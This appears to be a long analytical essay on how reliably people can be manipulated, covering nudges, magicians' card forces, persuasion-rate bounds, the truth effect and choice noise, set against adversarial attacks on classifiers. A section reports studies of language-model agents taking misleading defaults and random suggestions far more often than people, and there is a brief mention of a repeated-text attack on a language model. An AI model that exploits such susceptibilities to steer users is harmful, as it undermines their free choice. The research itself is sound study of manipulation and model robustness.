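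The point about symmetry is good, but the new averages don't show much. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a mean of about 0.8 standard deviations. The standard deviations that Replication Index reports, 0.3 and 0.5, would therefore give averages of 0.24 and 0.40 even if nudges had no effect on average. These figures mostly restate how much the effects vary. They would show what a nudger could expect only if the nudger could tell beforehand which nudges would have positive effects.

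Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, reports on a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering more than 1,600 studies. The corrected average effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the synthesis found no reliable way to identify the contexts where nudges succeed. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites an average impact of 1.4% in trials by government and private nudge units, against 8.7% in academic studies. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object that such averages combine results that can't be compared.

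The dispute matters less for the reliability gap than its intensity suggests. Even the original estimate of 0.43, taken at face value, means that 19 more people in 100 choose the option. No one in the dispute claims that a typical nudge will change a particular person's choice.

### Card forcing

Magicians can do much better than that. A force is a technique for making a spectator choose a particular card while believing that the choice is free. In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a professional magician stopped people on university campuses and in the streets of Vancouver. The magician flipped through a deck in about half a second and asked each person to choose a card by looking at one. One card stayed in view longer than the others and was probably the only one people could see clearly.

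Of 105 people, 103 (98%) named that card, and 91% of those 103 said they had felt free to choose any card. Olson and colleagues asked 61 of them why they had chosen it. Just over half had no reason, and ten gave explanations that can't have been right. Eight of the ten mentioned the card's bright colour, including some who had chosen a black card.

The 98% rate excludes three attempts in which the magician made handling errors, and the first person on each of the ten days, whom Olson and colleagues treated as practice. Counting the three errors as failures would lower the rate to about 95%, which is still very high by the standards of the nudge literature.

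Other versions of the trick work much less often. Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, tried the same kind of visual force on 31 people in a shopping mall and succeeded with 14. They also tried the classic force, in which the magician times the handling of the deck so that the right card reaches the spectator's fingers at the moment of picking, and succeeded with 17 of the same 31. Both forces worked on eight people, close to the 7.7 expected if success with one were unrelated to success with the other. The sample is small, but it gives no sign of a group of people on whom any force will work.

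Both teams then moved the visual force to a screen, where they could measure the timing. Olson and colleagues showed 43 students 28 rapid sequences of 26 cards. The target card appeared for 150 milliseconds and each of the others for 20 to 70. Students chose the target 30% of the time, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Shalom and colleagues showed films of a magician riffling cards, and viewers chose the card that was visible longest in 21% of trials, compared with 2% expected by chance.

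In the films, making the influence much stronger also made it more noticeable. Differences in duration below 120 milliseconds had no effect. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, a card became up to ten times as likely to be chosen, though its chance was still only about 10%, and viewers didn't feel any less free. Above 200 milliseconds, the influence grew much stronger, but viewers tended to report that something had pushed them. People in the Vancouver experiment mostly missed a very strong push, so the relationship isn't fixed. A live performer may make people feel freer. Shalom and colleagues' participants felt much freer with the magician in the mall than viewers did in the laboratory, although different people took part.

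### A force made of words and gestures

The British illusionist Derren Brown devised a force that uses no cards. The performer asks a spectator to imagine a card and works hints at the three of diamonds into the patter. The performer traces a diamond shape with their hands while describing a screen in the spectator's mind, then points three times to where the symbols on the card would be.

Pailhès and Kuhn tested this on 90 people in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, some live and some on video. Sixteen (17.8%) chose the three of diamonds, while none did in a comparison group of 23 who watched the same performer without the hints. In a separate study of 240 people, 15.4% chose it. Live performance made no significant difference, and people who chose the target card felt as free as those who didn't.

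Pailhès and Kuhn point out that the hints, only a few gestures, made the target about nine times as likely as chance. The force still fails with more than four people in five. They note that magicians rarely use it, and that those who do have a backup for when it fails.

### Illusions that nearly everyone shares

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The line with inward-pointing heads looks longer to almost everyone with normal sight. In the checker-shadow illusion, a drawing of a chessboard with a shadow across it contains two squares printed in exactly the same grey, but one looks far lighter than the other. Viewers can confirm that the lines or squares match by measuring the lines or covering the rest of the board, but the illusion returns as soon as they look at the whole picture again.

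Strong illusions are the closest thing here to the universal perturbations that fool a network on most pictures. The same image works on viewer after viewer because human visual systems are so alike. Unlike a sales pitch, it also keeps working on people who know about it. But an illusion controls only how something looks, so someone who has to cut a plank to the length of one of the lines can measure the line with a ruler and cut correctly.

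### What the reliable cases have in common

Good forces leave little time for thought. *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* describes magicians as seeking fast, automatic answers and avoiding reflective ones, and says that forces range from certain to merely likely to succeed. In 1894, the psychologist Alfred Binet found that most people offered three objects in a row take the middle one, and he attributed the conjuror's success to spectators' mental laziness, as *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* recounts.

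The spectator also has no reason to resist, because it doesn't matter to them which card they pick. The same trick might work less well on someone choosing a pension. Pailhès and Kuhn report that some forcing principles also work when people have stronger preferences, for instance about holiday destinations, but people choosing a holiday in an experiment aren't actually buying one.

According to Shalom and colleagues, magicians have used the classic force for centuries and have known since at least 1959 that spectators favour the last cards in a riffle and the ones they see longest. Magicians refined these tricks on earlier audiences, so a visual force is open-loop by the time a new spectator sees it. The classic force is partly closed-loop, because the magician times it to the movement of the spectator's hand.

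None of this explains why Brown's gestures fail so often, since that force is also quick, the stakes are just as low, and an expert designed it. But it lacks control over what the spectator can choose from. In Vancouver, people could clearly see only one card, whereas someone imagining a card can choose any of the 52. The on-screen versions fall in between, because the target stood out but viewers could still make out some of the other cards. Limiting what people can see or choose seems to account for most of the difference between 98% and 18%.

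An attacker's perturbation budget is how much of the input they may change, and a magician's is very large. A magician can hide nearly the whole deck, whereas the textbook attacker has to leave a picture of bananas looking like bananas. Some tricks even let the spectator choose freely, because every choice leads to the same ending.

Stage performances also make forces look more reliable than they are, because the audience doesn't see the failures. Shalom and colleagues say that magicians prepare alternative endings in case a force fails, and become good at spotting susceptible spectators. When a force failed in the mall, the magician produced the chosen card by sleight of hand, and no spectator detected it. Similarly, a reader of an attack paper sees only whether any of the attempts succeeded.

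### The same nudges on language models

Cherep and colleagues gave the basket game to 14 language models, showing the table as text and providing commands for uncovering cells and choosing baskets. The models played roughly 300 to 340 games for each type of nudge, and Cherep and colleagues compared the results with those of Callaway and colleagues' human players.

Besides the default, the experiment included suggestions and highlighting. A suggestion recommended a random basket, either at the start or after the player had provisionally chosen another. Highlighting let players uncover one row of prizes for 1 point per cell instead of 3, and was misleading when that row was not the most valuable one.

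| Response to the nudge | People | Models that differed clearly from people |
|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | 94% to 100% |
| Switched to a late random suggestion | 25% | 42% to 77%, but 7% and 13% for two models |
| Uncovered a misleadingly highlighted row first | 57% | 83% to 100% |

Four models took the default every time. That is as reliable as an attack on a classifier, although nobody had searched for an effective manipulation or used a gradient. Near-certain success can evidently come from the target as well as from the attacker's method. But taking the default was usually beneficial, so the random suggestions give better evidence of blind compliance. People accepted an early random suggestion 35% of the time, and eight of the models did so significantly more often, although the suggested basket was no better than any other on average.

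The strongest reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly behaved like people. OpenAI's GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but less often than people did with medium reasoning. Low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal, and medium cost about 100 times as much.

These models are now more than a year old, but *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found similar effects in software agents that operate web pages. Six models chose between products that they picked about equally often without a nudge. When one product was preselected, agents took it about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with extensive reasoning. When the nudge was a sign that other people favoured a product, extra reasoning instead raised how often agents chose it, from 96% to 98%.

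Cherep distinguishes such nudges from adversarial attacks in an interview with Dolan (2026), *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. Engineers may be able to detect and remove an attack, but every shop and website has to present its options somehow, so an agent will always meet nudges of some kind.

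## What an average effect can reveal about one person

In a one-shot experiment, each person sees one version of a message or question and answers once. The result shows how far the manipulation moved the group's average answer, but not how many people changed their answer or which ones, even if the experiment tests a million people instead of a hundred.

### The answer nobody sees

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Suppose a manipulator wants people to give a target answer, which is scored 1, while every other answer is scored 0. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score of the answer they would give after the manipulation, and Y(0) is the score of the answer they would give without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 for someone who would give the target answer only if manipulated, −1 for someone who would give it only if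 not manipulated, and 0 for someone whose score would be the same either way.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) uses the example of the American news channel Fox News and votes for Republican presidential candidates. If a viewer votes Republican, the channel may have changed their mind, or they may have meant to vote that way all along. To find out, a researcher would need to know how the same person would have voted in the same election without watching the channel, which no one can observe.

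An attacker can compare a classifier's output on a clean picture with its output on the altered one, because the classifier's weights stay the same between the two. Nobody can return a person to the state they were in before they read a message, so nobody can observe how that person would have responded both with and without it.

When the outcome is yes or no, everyone belongs to one of four groups:

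| Answer without the manipulation | Answer with it | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other | Target | t (moved toward the target) |
| Target | Other | a (moved away from it) |
| Target | Target | s |
| Other | Other | n |

### Bounds on the number of people moved

An experimenter who assigns people to versions at random learns two numbers. One is p₁, the share who choose the target after the manipulation, and the other is p₀, the share who choose it without. From the table,

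p₁ = s + t and p₀ = s + a, so p₁ − p₀ = t − a.

The average treatment effect is therefore a net figure, the people won over minus the people put off. It doesn't determine t, but it does limit it. Because a can't be negative, t must be at least p₁ − p₀. Everyone in t chooses the target after the manipulation, so t can't exceed p₁. They all choose something else without it, so t can't exceed 1 − p₀ either. Together:

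max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ t ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The same reasoning gives max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ a ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁) for the people moved away.

Suppose 40% of people choose the target in the control group and 60% do after the manipulation. Then the manipulation moved between 20% and 60% of people toward the target and between 0% and 40% away from it. At one extreme, it changed the answers of only 20 people in 100, all toward the target. At the other, it changed everyone's answer, 60 toward the target and 40 away from it. The experimenter would see the same data in both cases.

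In the disease problem, 72% of students given the "saved" wording chose the sure option, compared with 22% of those given the other wording. Ignoring sampling error, this means that the "saved" wording moved between 50% and 72% of students toward the sure option and up to 22% away from it. At least half the group would therefore have answered the two wordings differently.

These limits are a case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived sharp versions of them for questions about causes. "Sharp" means that every value between the limits fits the data, so the same two numbers can't give narrower limits. Randomization doesn't narrow them either, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out. It shows how common each answer is under each version, but not how often each pair of answers occurs in the same person.

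The far ends of the range require implausible groups of people. Hardly anyone would believe that a leaflet changed the mind of everybody who read it, 40% of them in the wrong direction. But that judgment has to come from what the experimenter already knows about leaflets and people, rather than from the experiment.

### The persuasion rate

Someone who would have chosen the target anyway can't be a success for the manipulator. Jun and Lee therefore define the persuasion rate as the share who choose the target after the message among those who would not have chosen it otherwise. If the message puts nobody off, this equals

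(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

In the example, the persuasion rate is 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%. A message that raises support from 10% to 20% has a persuasion rate of 11%, and one that raises it from 80% to 90% has a rate of 50%, although the average treatment effect is 10 points in both cases.

The persuasion rate is the closest human counterpart of the attack success rate, which usually leaves out pictures the classifier already got wrong. It is 64% for the "saved" wording of the disease problem and about 76% for the default in the basket game. These rates are fairer to compare with attacks on classifiers than the raw differences of 50 and 37 points, which make the two manipulations look much weaker.

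They also depend on the assumption that nobody moves away from the target, which economists call monotonicity. Without it, the persuasion rate of 33% in the 40-and-60 example becomes a range from 33% to 100%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) argues that the assumption is plausible for persuasive messages because they push in one direction. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) treats its estimated effect as a lower bound if some people may have reacted against the message, since people who move away from the target can only reduce the average effect.

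Outside the laboratory, people may also never see the message. A researcher can give free newspaper subscriptions to a random half of a town but can't make anyone read the paper. Suppose the subscriptions raise a candidate's support from 40% to 42%. The persuasion rate of *reading* the paper is then at least 0.02 / 0.60, or about 3%. If the researcher doesn't know who read it, the upper limit is 100%, because perhaps only a few people did and it convinced them all. Jun and Lee show that a popular formula, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007 to correct for exposure, doesn't in general give the persuasion rate of any actual population. Its approximate form can even exceed 100%.

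Sometimes the upper limit on a persuasion rate is more informative than the lower one. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed data on televised election debates without assuming that viewers and non-viewers were otherwise alike. Even the highest persuasion rates compatible with the data were modest, so if the monotonicity assumptions hold, debates don't win over a large share of their viewers.

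### Dividing people into subgroups

Knowing more about the people narrows the bounds. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derived narrower bounds from covariates, characteristics such as age or political party that researchers record for each person.

Suppose the people in the 40-and-60 example live half in the city and half in the country. In the city, the message raises the share choosing the target from 10% to 30%, and in the country from 70% to 90%. Applying the bounds to each half separately gives between 20% and 30% moved toward the target and at most 10% moved away. The upper limit on the share moved toward the target in the whole group falls from 60% to 30%, because only 10% of people in the city could be put off the target and only 30% of people in the country were left to win over.

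Comparing subgroups can also prove that some people moved away from the target. If the message raised the share from 20% to 80% in the city and lowered it from 60% to 40% in the country, the overall figures would still be 40% and 60%. But at least a fifth of the country people, a tenth of everyone, must have moved away from the target. *What's the Harm?* (2022) extends this to many characteristics at once, using machine learning to predict how likely each answer is for people with each combination of characteristics. It also warns that even when the bounds prove that a treatment harms some people, it can be hard to identify them.

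*Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) warns that searching through subgroups raises the rate of false discoveries. If none of 20 independent subgroups has a real effect, testing each at the usual 5% significance level still gives a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect". An AI company or advertiser that claims to have found a highly persuadable type of person therefore has to show that the same type responds in new data.

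In the largest study of this sort among the persuasion research cited here, *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for circumstances in which the usual small average effect becomes large. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The effects stayed small regardless of the message, its sender or the viewer's party. This makes it less likely that the average hides a large and easily identified group of persuadable voters. A susceptible minority could still exist if its members are spread across both parties and share few traits that a survey would record.

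### Comparing the spread of answers

If a message raises everyone's score on an attitude scale by the same amount, the average rises but the spread of scores stays the same. If the message moves some people a lot and others not at all, or in the opposite direction, the spread usually grows. An experimenter can therefore look for differences in how people responded by comparing the standard deviation of scores between those who saw the message and those who didn't.

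Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tried this on an experiment about gun control. In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. One group saw no information. The others saw graphs from an invented academic article, with evidence for or against gun control. Guess and Coppock wanted to know whether anyone's views would move against the evidence they saw, as several theories of political psychology predict.

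The average score on an index of attitudes to gun control was −0.03 with no information, 0.06 after the supporting evidence and 0.00 after the opposing evidence, each with a standard error of 0.04. Supporters and opponents of gun control showed no sign of backlash when analysed separately. The standard deviations didn't appear to differ between the three groups.

Guess and Coppock call the comparison of spreads only partially informative, and the arithmetic suggests that even this may overstate its value. The standard errors imply that the index has a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, more than three times the average effect of the supporting evidence, and were unrelated to people's starting attitudes. The standard deviation of answers would then rise from 1 to √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.04. With around 700 people in each group, sampling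 error alone could easily produce a difference that size.

The trouble goes deeper than sample size. The variance of the individual effects is

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without the message and ρ is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. Nobody observes ρ. If both standard deviations are exactly 1, the standard deviation of the effects can be anything from 0 (everyone moves equally) to 2 (the highest scorers become the lowest and vice versa). For yes-or-no outcomes, the comparison is no use at all, because the variance is just p(1 − p). In the 40-and-60 example it is 0.24 in both groups, whether 20% of people changed their answer or all of them did.

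### Testing one person many times

The direct way to learn about one person is to test that person repeatedly. In a crossover experiment, everyone gets both versions, half in each order, so that practice and fatigue affect both versions equally. In a longer single-person design, the experimenter asks dozens of similar questions, randomly choosing which version of each to use, and then compares the person's answers to the two versions.

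With so many questions, the noise in one person's choices partly averages out, and the effect on that person becomes a difference between two averages, or between two probabilities of giving the target answer. Memory is still a problem because earlier questions may affect later answers.

Repetition, a very old technique of persuasion, suits this design well. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, even when it is false. Psychologists call this the truth effect, and they can measure it in a single person by mixing repeated statements with new ones.

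Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, collected eight sets of data on the effect, with 1,105 people and 38,904 judgments. They put all ratings on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). In one set, 267 people rated 20 statements each, half of them repeated. The average effect of repetition was 0.20, but the measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.34 across people, and some were negative.

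It is tempting to read this variation as variation in susceptibility, and that is a mistake. One person's ratings scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.5 from statement to statement. With ten statements of each sort, the standard error of that person's measured effect is

√(0.5²/10 + 0.5²/10) ≈ 0.22

Even if all 267 people had a true effect of exactly 0.20, noise would make nearly one in five appear to trust repeated statements *less*. That noise accounts for more than two fifths of the variance between people in that data set, so anyone who picked the highest scorers as easy targets would be picking partly on luck.

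Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, worked out how many questions a good measurement takes. They define γ as the standard deviation of true effects between people divided by the standard deviation of one person's ratings. The reliability of the measurement, meaning the correlation to expect between two runs of the same experiment on the same people, is then

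γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

where L is the number of statements in each condition. Across the experiments they reanalysed, γ ranged from 0.03 to 0.81 with a median of 0.41, and the median reliability was 0.62. At the median γ, a reliability of 0.9 would take 107 repeated and 107 new statements per person. At the lowest, it would take about 20,000 of each.

The differences between people can also shrink over time. In a study that tested the same people at several delays, the standard deviation of true effects was 0.29 right after the first reading, 0.16 a day later and 0.04 after a week.

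When researchers have enough data to test each person separately, they can estimate how common an effect is. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* develops this approach. Suppose 24 of 100 people test positive, and the test has a 5% false positive rate. If the test detects everyone who is affected, about 20 people are affected, and the other four positives are the 5% of the 80 unaffected people who test positive by chance.

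### Whether everyone shifts in the same direction

A hierarchical model analyzes everyone's data together, treating each person's true effect as a draw from a population distribution and estimating that distribution and the noise at the same time. It moves the estimates for people with extreme results towards the average, because extreme results are more likely to be partly due to luck.

Schnuerch and colleagues compared four models of the truth effect. In the first, nobody has an effect. In the second, everyone has the same effect. In the third, effects differ in size but are all positive. In the fourth, effects follow a bell curve that may extend below zero. They calculated which model best predicted the data.

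In five of the eight data sets, the evidence favored the bell curve over its nearest rival by roughly a thousand to one. Schnuerch and colleagues concluded that a minority of people really do discount what they have heard before. In two other data sets, where a week passed between the first reading and the ratings, the evidence clearly favored the model with one common effect, and the last data set was ambiguous.

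Schnuerch and colleagues were confident that a minority of people had a negative effect, but they could identify almost none of them. The fitted bell curves implied that around 20% of people had a negative effect. When the researchers required odds of three to one to classify someone, they could classify 69.3% of people in the five data sets as having a positive effect and 1.3% as having a negative one, with 29.4% undecided.

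Later work suggests that repetition may not make anyone less likely to believe a statement. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* followed 113 people in Belgium and 430 in the United Kingdom through five sessions over 33 days, collecting 108,600 judgments. Individual differences persisted across the sessions. Many people had a stable effect close to zero and relatively few had a large one, but there was no evidence that anyone had a reversed effect. In *The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition*, Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch similarly found two classes of people in two data sets, one with a positive effect and one with none. Perhaps surprisingly, people who enjoy hard thinking were more likely to belong to the susceptible class.

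The change of mind probably came about because none of the four original models allowed some people to have no effect while others had a positive one. Only a bell curve could put many people near zero and still fit large effects elsewhere, but a bell curve wide enough to do that also includes negative effects. Symmetric curves caused the same problem in the nudge dispute. *Assessing qualitative individual differences with Bayesian hierarchical latent-mixture models* adds the missing option, with separate classes for positive, negative and zero effects.

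Even when the mean and spread of an effect are well known, the share of people it influences depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. *An overview of TED*, which analyses a database of truth-effect experiments with more than 8,000 people, estimates a mean effect of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.10 between people. If the effects follow a bell curve, the effect is reversed for about 21% of people. But the mean and standard deviation would be the same if 39% of people had an effect of 0.205 and everyone else had none.

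### What repeated attempts achieve

A small average effect can come from a weak influence on everyone or a strong influence on a few people, though people often assume the first. *Bayesian p-curve mixture models as a tool to dissociate effect size* explains that the average depends both on how strongly the affected people respond and on how many of them there are. For example, if a message raises the share choosing the target from 50% to 60%, it may have raised everyone's chance by ten points, or it may have made one person in five certain to choose the target and had no effect on the rest.

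A group result can be true of only a few of the group's members. *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies* reports an interaction between two manipulations that affect whether people classify claims as true, but only 19.3% of participants showed the full pattern in their own 24 responses. The true share may be higher, because noise will have hidden the pattern in some participants' responses, but the group result clearly doesn't describe a typical participant.

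The distinction doesn't change the odds for a manipulator who can try only once, but it matters a great deal for one who can keep trying. Suppose a manipulation succeeds on 10% of attempts on average, and the manipulator makes 20 attempts on one person and needs only one success.

Suppose a manipulator makes 20 independent attempts on each person, and every attempt has a 10% chance of success. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the manipulator would succeed at least once with about 88% of people.

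If instead one person in ten always yields and the others never do, the success rate after 20 attempts is still 10%, because everyone who can be persuaded yields on the first attempt.

A more realistic case lies in between. A Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution describes a population in which the average chance is 10% but half of the people have a chance below about 5%, nearly a quarter have a chance below 1%, and around 8% have a chance above 30%. The probability that all of n attempts fail is then the product

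(4.5/5) × (5.5/6) × (6.5/7) × …

with n factors. For 20 attempts it comes to 42%, so the manipulator succeeds with 58% of people.

| Attempts per person | Same 10% chance for all | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | One in ten always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 32% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 58% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 10% |

The middle column grows slowly because each failure makes it more likely that this person is hard to influence. The chance of success is 10% on the first attempt, 5% after five failures, 3.3% after ten, and 2.1% after nineteen. If everyone had the same chance, failures would not change the estimate, and the twentieth attempt would be as likely to succeed as the first.

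Two attempts per person can distinguish the three populations, which a single attempt can't do because all three produce a 10% success rate. Out of 1,000 people, both attempts would succeed with about 10 if everyone has the same chance, 25 under the Beta distribution, and 100 if one in ten always yields. The experimenter only has to make sure that the first attempt doesn't affect the second.

Real attempts often affect each other. According to Zajdler and Schnuerch, repeating a statement makes it more believable, but the second encounter adds the most and each later one adds less. Twenty repetitions of one slogan are therefore not independent attempts, and the 88% is a poor forecast for them even if everyone is equally susceptible.

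The results of Wu and Lim's attack on the language model Jev came close to the all-or-nothing population, since a given text nearly always either failed on every repeat or worked on most of them. Resending a failed text would have gained very little, so their attacker had to find a different one.

A manipulator can likewise switch to a different manipulation. How much this helps depends on whether the people who resisted the first also resist the next. For example, the two card forces in the shopping mall seemed to succeed or fail independently of each other. Each worked on about half of the 31 people, but at least one worked on 23 of them (74%).

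## Repeated-choice experiments: how random a person's decisions are

Choice noise is the variation in one person's answers to the same question under unchanged conditions. Because of it, a manipulator who knew exactly which message suited a given person could still fail. Experimenters can measure this noise by asking the same person the same question more than once. It may not explain all of the difference in reliability between attacks on classifiers and manipulation of people.

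### Gambling for small change

In 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee had ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen gamble with small amounts of real money. Moscati describes the game in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The experimenters showed a hand of poker dice and named a prize for beating it. A player could refuse the offer or bet five cents that a roll of five dice would beat the hand. Players knew the odds and got the same offers repeatedly.

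The economic theory that Mosteller and Nogee were testing assumed fixed preferences, so a player should always accept a given offer or always refuse it. Psychologists had reason to doubt this, because Louis Leon Thurstone had pointed out in 1927 that someone who compares the same two lights twice may pick a different one as the brighter. Mosteller and Nogee followed Thurstone and called a player indifferent to an offer if the player accepted it half the time. One student chose so erratically that the researchers could not work out what money was worth to that student. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise in Cognition* that the players were least consistent when accepting and refusing had nearly the same average payoff.

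### How often people reverse themselves

Sanborn and colleagues report that people reverse their choice about 25% of the time when they choose again between the same two gambles with similar average payoffs. Some of these reversals come from a drift towards safer gambles as people repeat the choices, rather than from noise. In an analysis that allowed for this drift, more than 14% of repeated answers were still inconsistent.

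Reversal rates are similar when experimenters find a person's point of indifference and then repeat a question close to it. People changed their answer 29.2% of the time in *Experience and rationality under risk*, and 24% of the time in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, which used gambles about health. People's choices also vary when no risk is involved. In *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, people said which colour they preferred in each of ten pairs, and saw each pair four times. They chose the same colour all four times in only about seven of the ten pairs.

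People rarely change their choice when offered the same two gambles again if one is better in every respect. For example, a gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than one with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Sanborn and colleagues cite reversal rates of 2.39% and 5.48% for gambles like these.

A reversal rate of 25% doesn't mean that people give an unusual answer 25% of the time. Suppose someone gives their favoured answer with probability q on each occasion, independently. Two answers then agree with probability

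x = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2

If x is 0.75, q is about 0.85, so someone who knew the favoured answer to every question could predict about 85% of this person's choices. But 25% of the answers would also change on a repeat if the person had fixed answers to half of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest, and then nobody could predict more than 75% of the choices. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* uses x and q as the lower and upper limits on the best possible model's accuracy.

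Perception experiments need a further step because vision researchers often hide a faint pattern in random speckle that differs from picture to picture. If a person gets 75% of the answers right, the errors may come from the speckle or from noise in the person's own nervous system. Researchers therefore show the same pictures twice in a different order, as *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes. If the speckle causes every error, the person will give the same answers both times. If every error is internal and all the pictures are equally hard, 37.5% of the answers will change. Researchers use the actual rate of changed answers to work out how much of the noise is internal.

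### Formulas for a noisy choice

Economists usually describe such behaviour with a random utility model. A person has a value u for each option, and chooses A over B when

u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0

where ε is a random error, drawn afresh for each choice. Errors are therefore most common when the two values are close, as Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, emphasize. If ε follows the logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal bell curve, the probability of choosing A is

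P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(A) − u(B)])

and the logit of the choice is simply the difference in value. The softmax rule extends this to any number of options and adds a parameter for the amount of noise:

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

When the temperature τ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when it is very high, they choose almost at random. Image classifiers normally compute their probabilities with the same formula, but they always report the most probable category, while the person in the model draws an option at random according to the probabilities.

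Psychologists often prefer evidence accumulation models, which also predict how long a decision takes. In the best known, the drift-diffusion model, a person keeps a running total X that starts at zero and changes at each moment:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α[u(A) − u(B)] + ε(t)

The person chooses A once the total passes a threshold θ, and B once it falls below −θ. In the continuous version of the model, with noise of variance 1, the logit of choosing A is 2θα[u(A) − u(B)]. People who set a higher threshold are more consistent, but slower. If L is the size of the logit, the average decision time is proportional to

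tanh(L/2) / (L/2)

Decisions therefore take longest at indifference. Someone who is 99% sure to choose one option needs only about 43% as long.

### Where the noise comes from

These formulas don't specify what ε is. One possibility is sensory noise, which is random error in the signals from the eyes and ears. It matters most when people get only a glimpse. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* compared people's performance in a visual search task with that of an ideal observer. Imprecise computation accounted for 92.6% of their shortfall when they could look for as long as they liked, but only about a third when the display lasted 67 milliseconds, probably because sensory noise was much higher.

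Sensory noise can't explain much of the inconsistency about gambles, because people don't misread a clearly printed "£30" a quarter of the time. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) traced most errors to the reasoning between seeing the evidence and choosing. People saw a series of tilted patterns and judged which category it came from. Each pattern was weak evidence, so they had to combine several. Errors grew with the number of patterns in a way that fitted noise at every step of the combining, but not noise only in the eye or in the final choice.

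Drugowitsch and colleagues also repeated exactly the same series. Someone with a wrong but consistent method would make the same mistakes again, but about two thirds of the variation was random. In a similar task, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart found that people were right 76.9% of the time, against 87.0% for a perfect reasoner with the same sensory errors (*Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*). Sanborn and colleagues report that learning payoffs by trial and error is also imprecise. The best model has noise in how people update their estimates, so one random slip carries over into later choices.

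Other people may vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. Ten pairs came up three times each, far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students answered at least one of them inconsistently. Later, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, which the students knew in advance. 71% still gave differing answers, even though moods hardly change within seconds and there was nothing new to work out. Of the students who explained why in a questionnaire, most said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge. The students could also pay five cents to have a computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

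Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that deliberate randomization was the main cause of the inconsistency, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues disagree. Nearly all the inconsistency was in four pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva had classed as hard, and the lotteries' average payoffs were much closer together in those pairs than in the easy pairs. Announcing the repetitions may also have suggested to the students that they should vary their answers.

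Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries, many of intermediate difficulty, and repeated each pair four times, well spread out. The students' answers differed for 18.79% of the pairs, and more often when the two lotteries were close in value. For each pair, the students then filled an imaginary urn with four balls, choosing how many stood for each lottery. If they had been mixing their earlier answers deliberately, the urns should have matched the frequencies of those answers, but statistically they did not. In another experiment, 221 people could pay for a coin flip, and they took it only 4.5% of the time.

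Many people apparently like to randomize when they have an easy way to do it. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), most people did so in most questions. But the urn results are more direct evidence of why people ordinarily reverse their choices, and they suggest that deliberate randomization is a minor cause. A related idea, that people choose each answer with a probability equal to their confidence that it is right, doesn't fit perception well either. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* tested this on three observers, and the consistency of their choices contradicted it.

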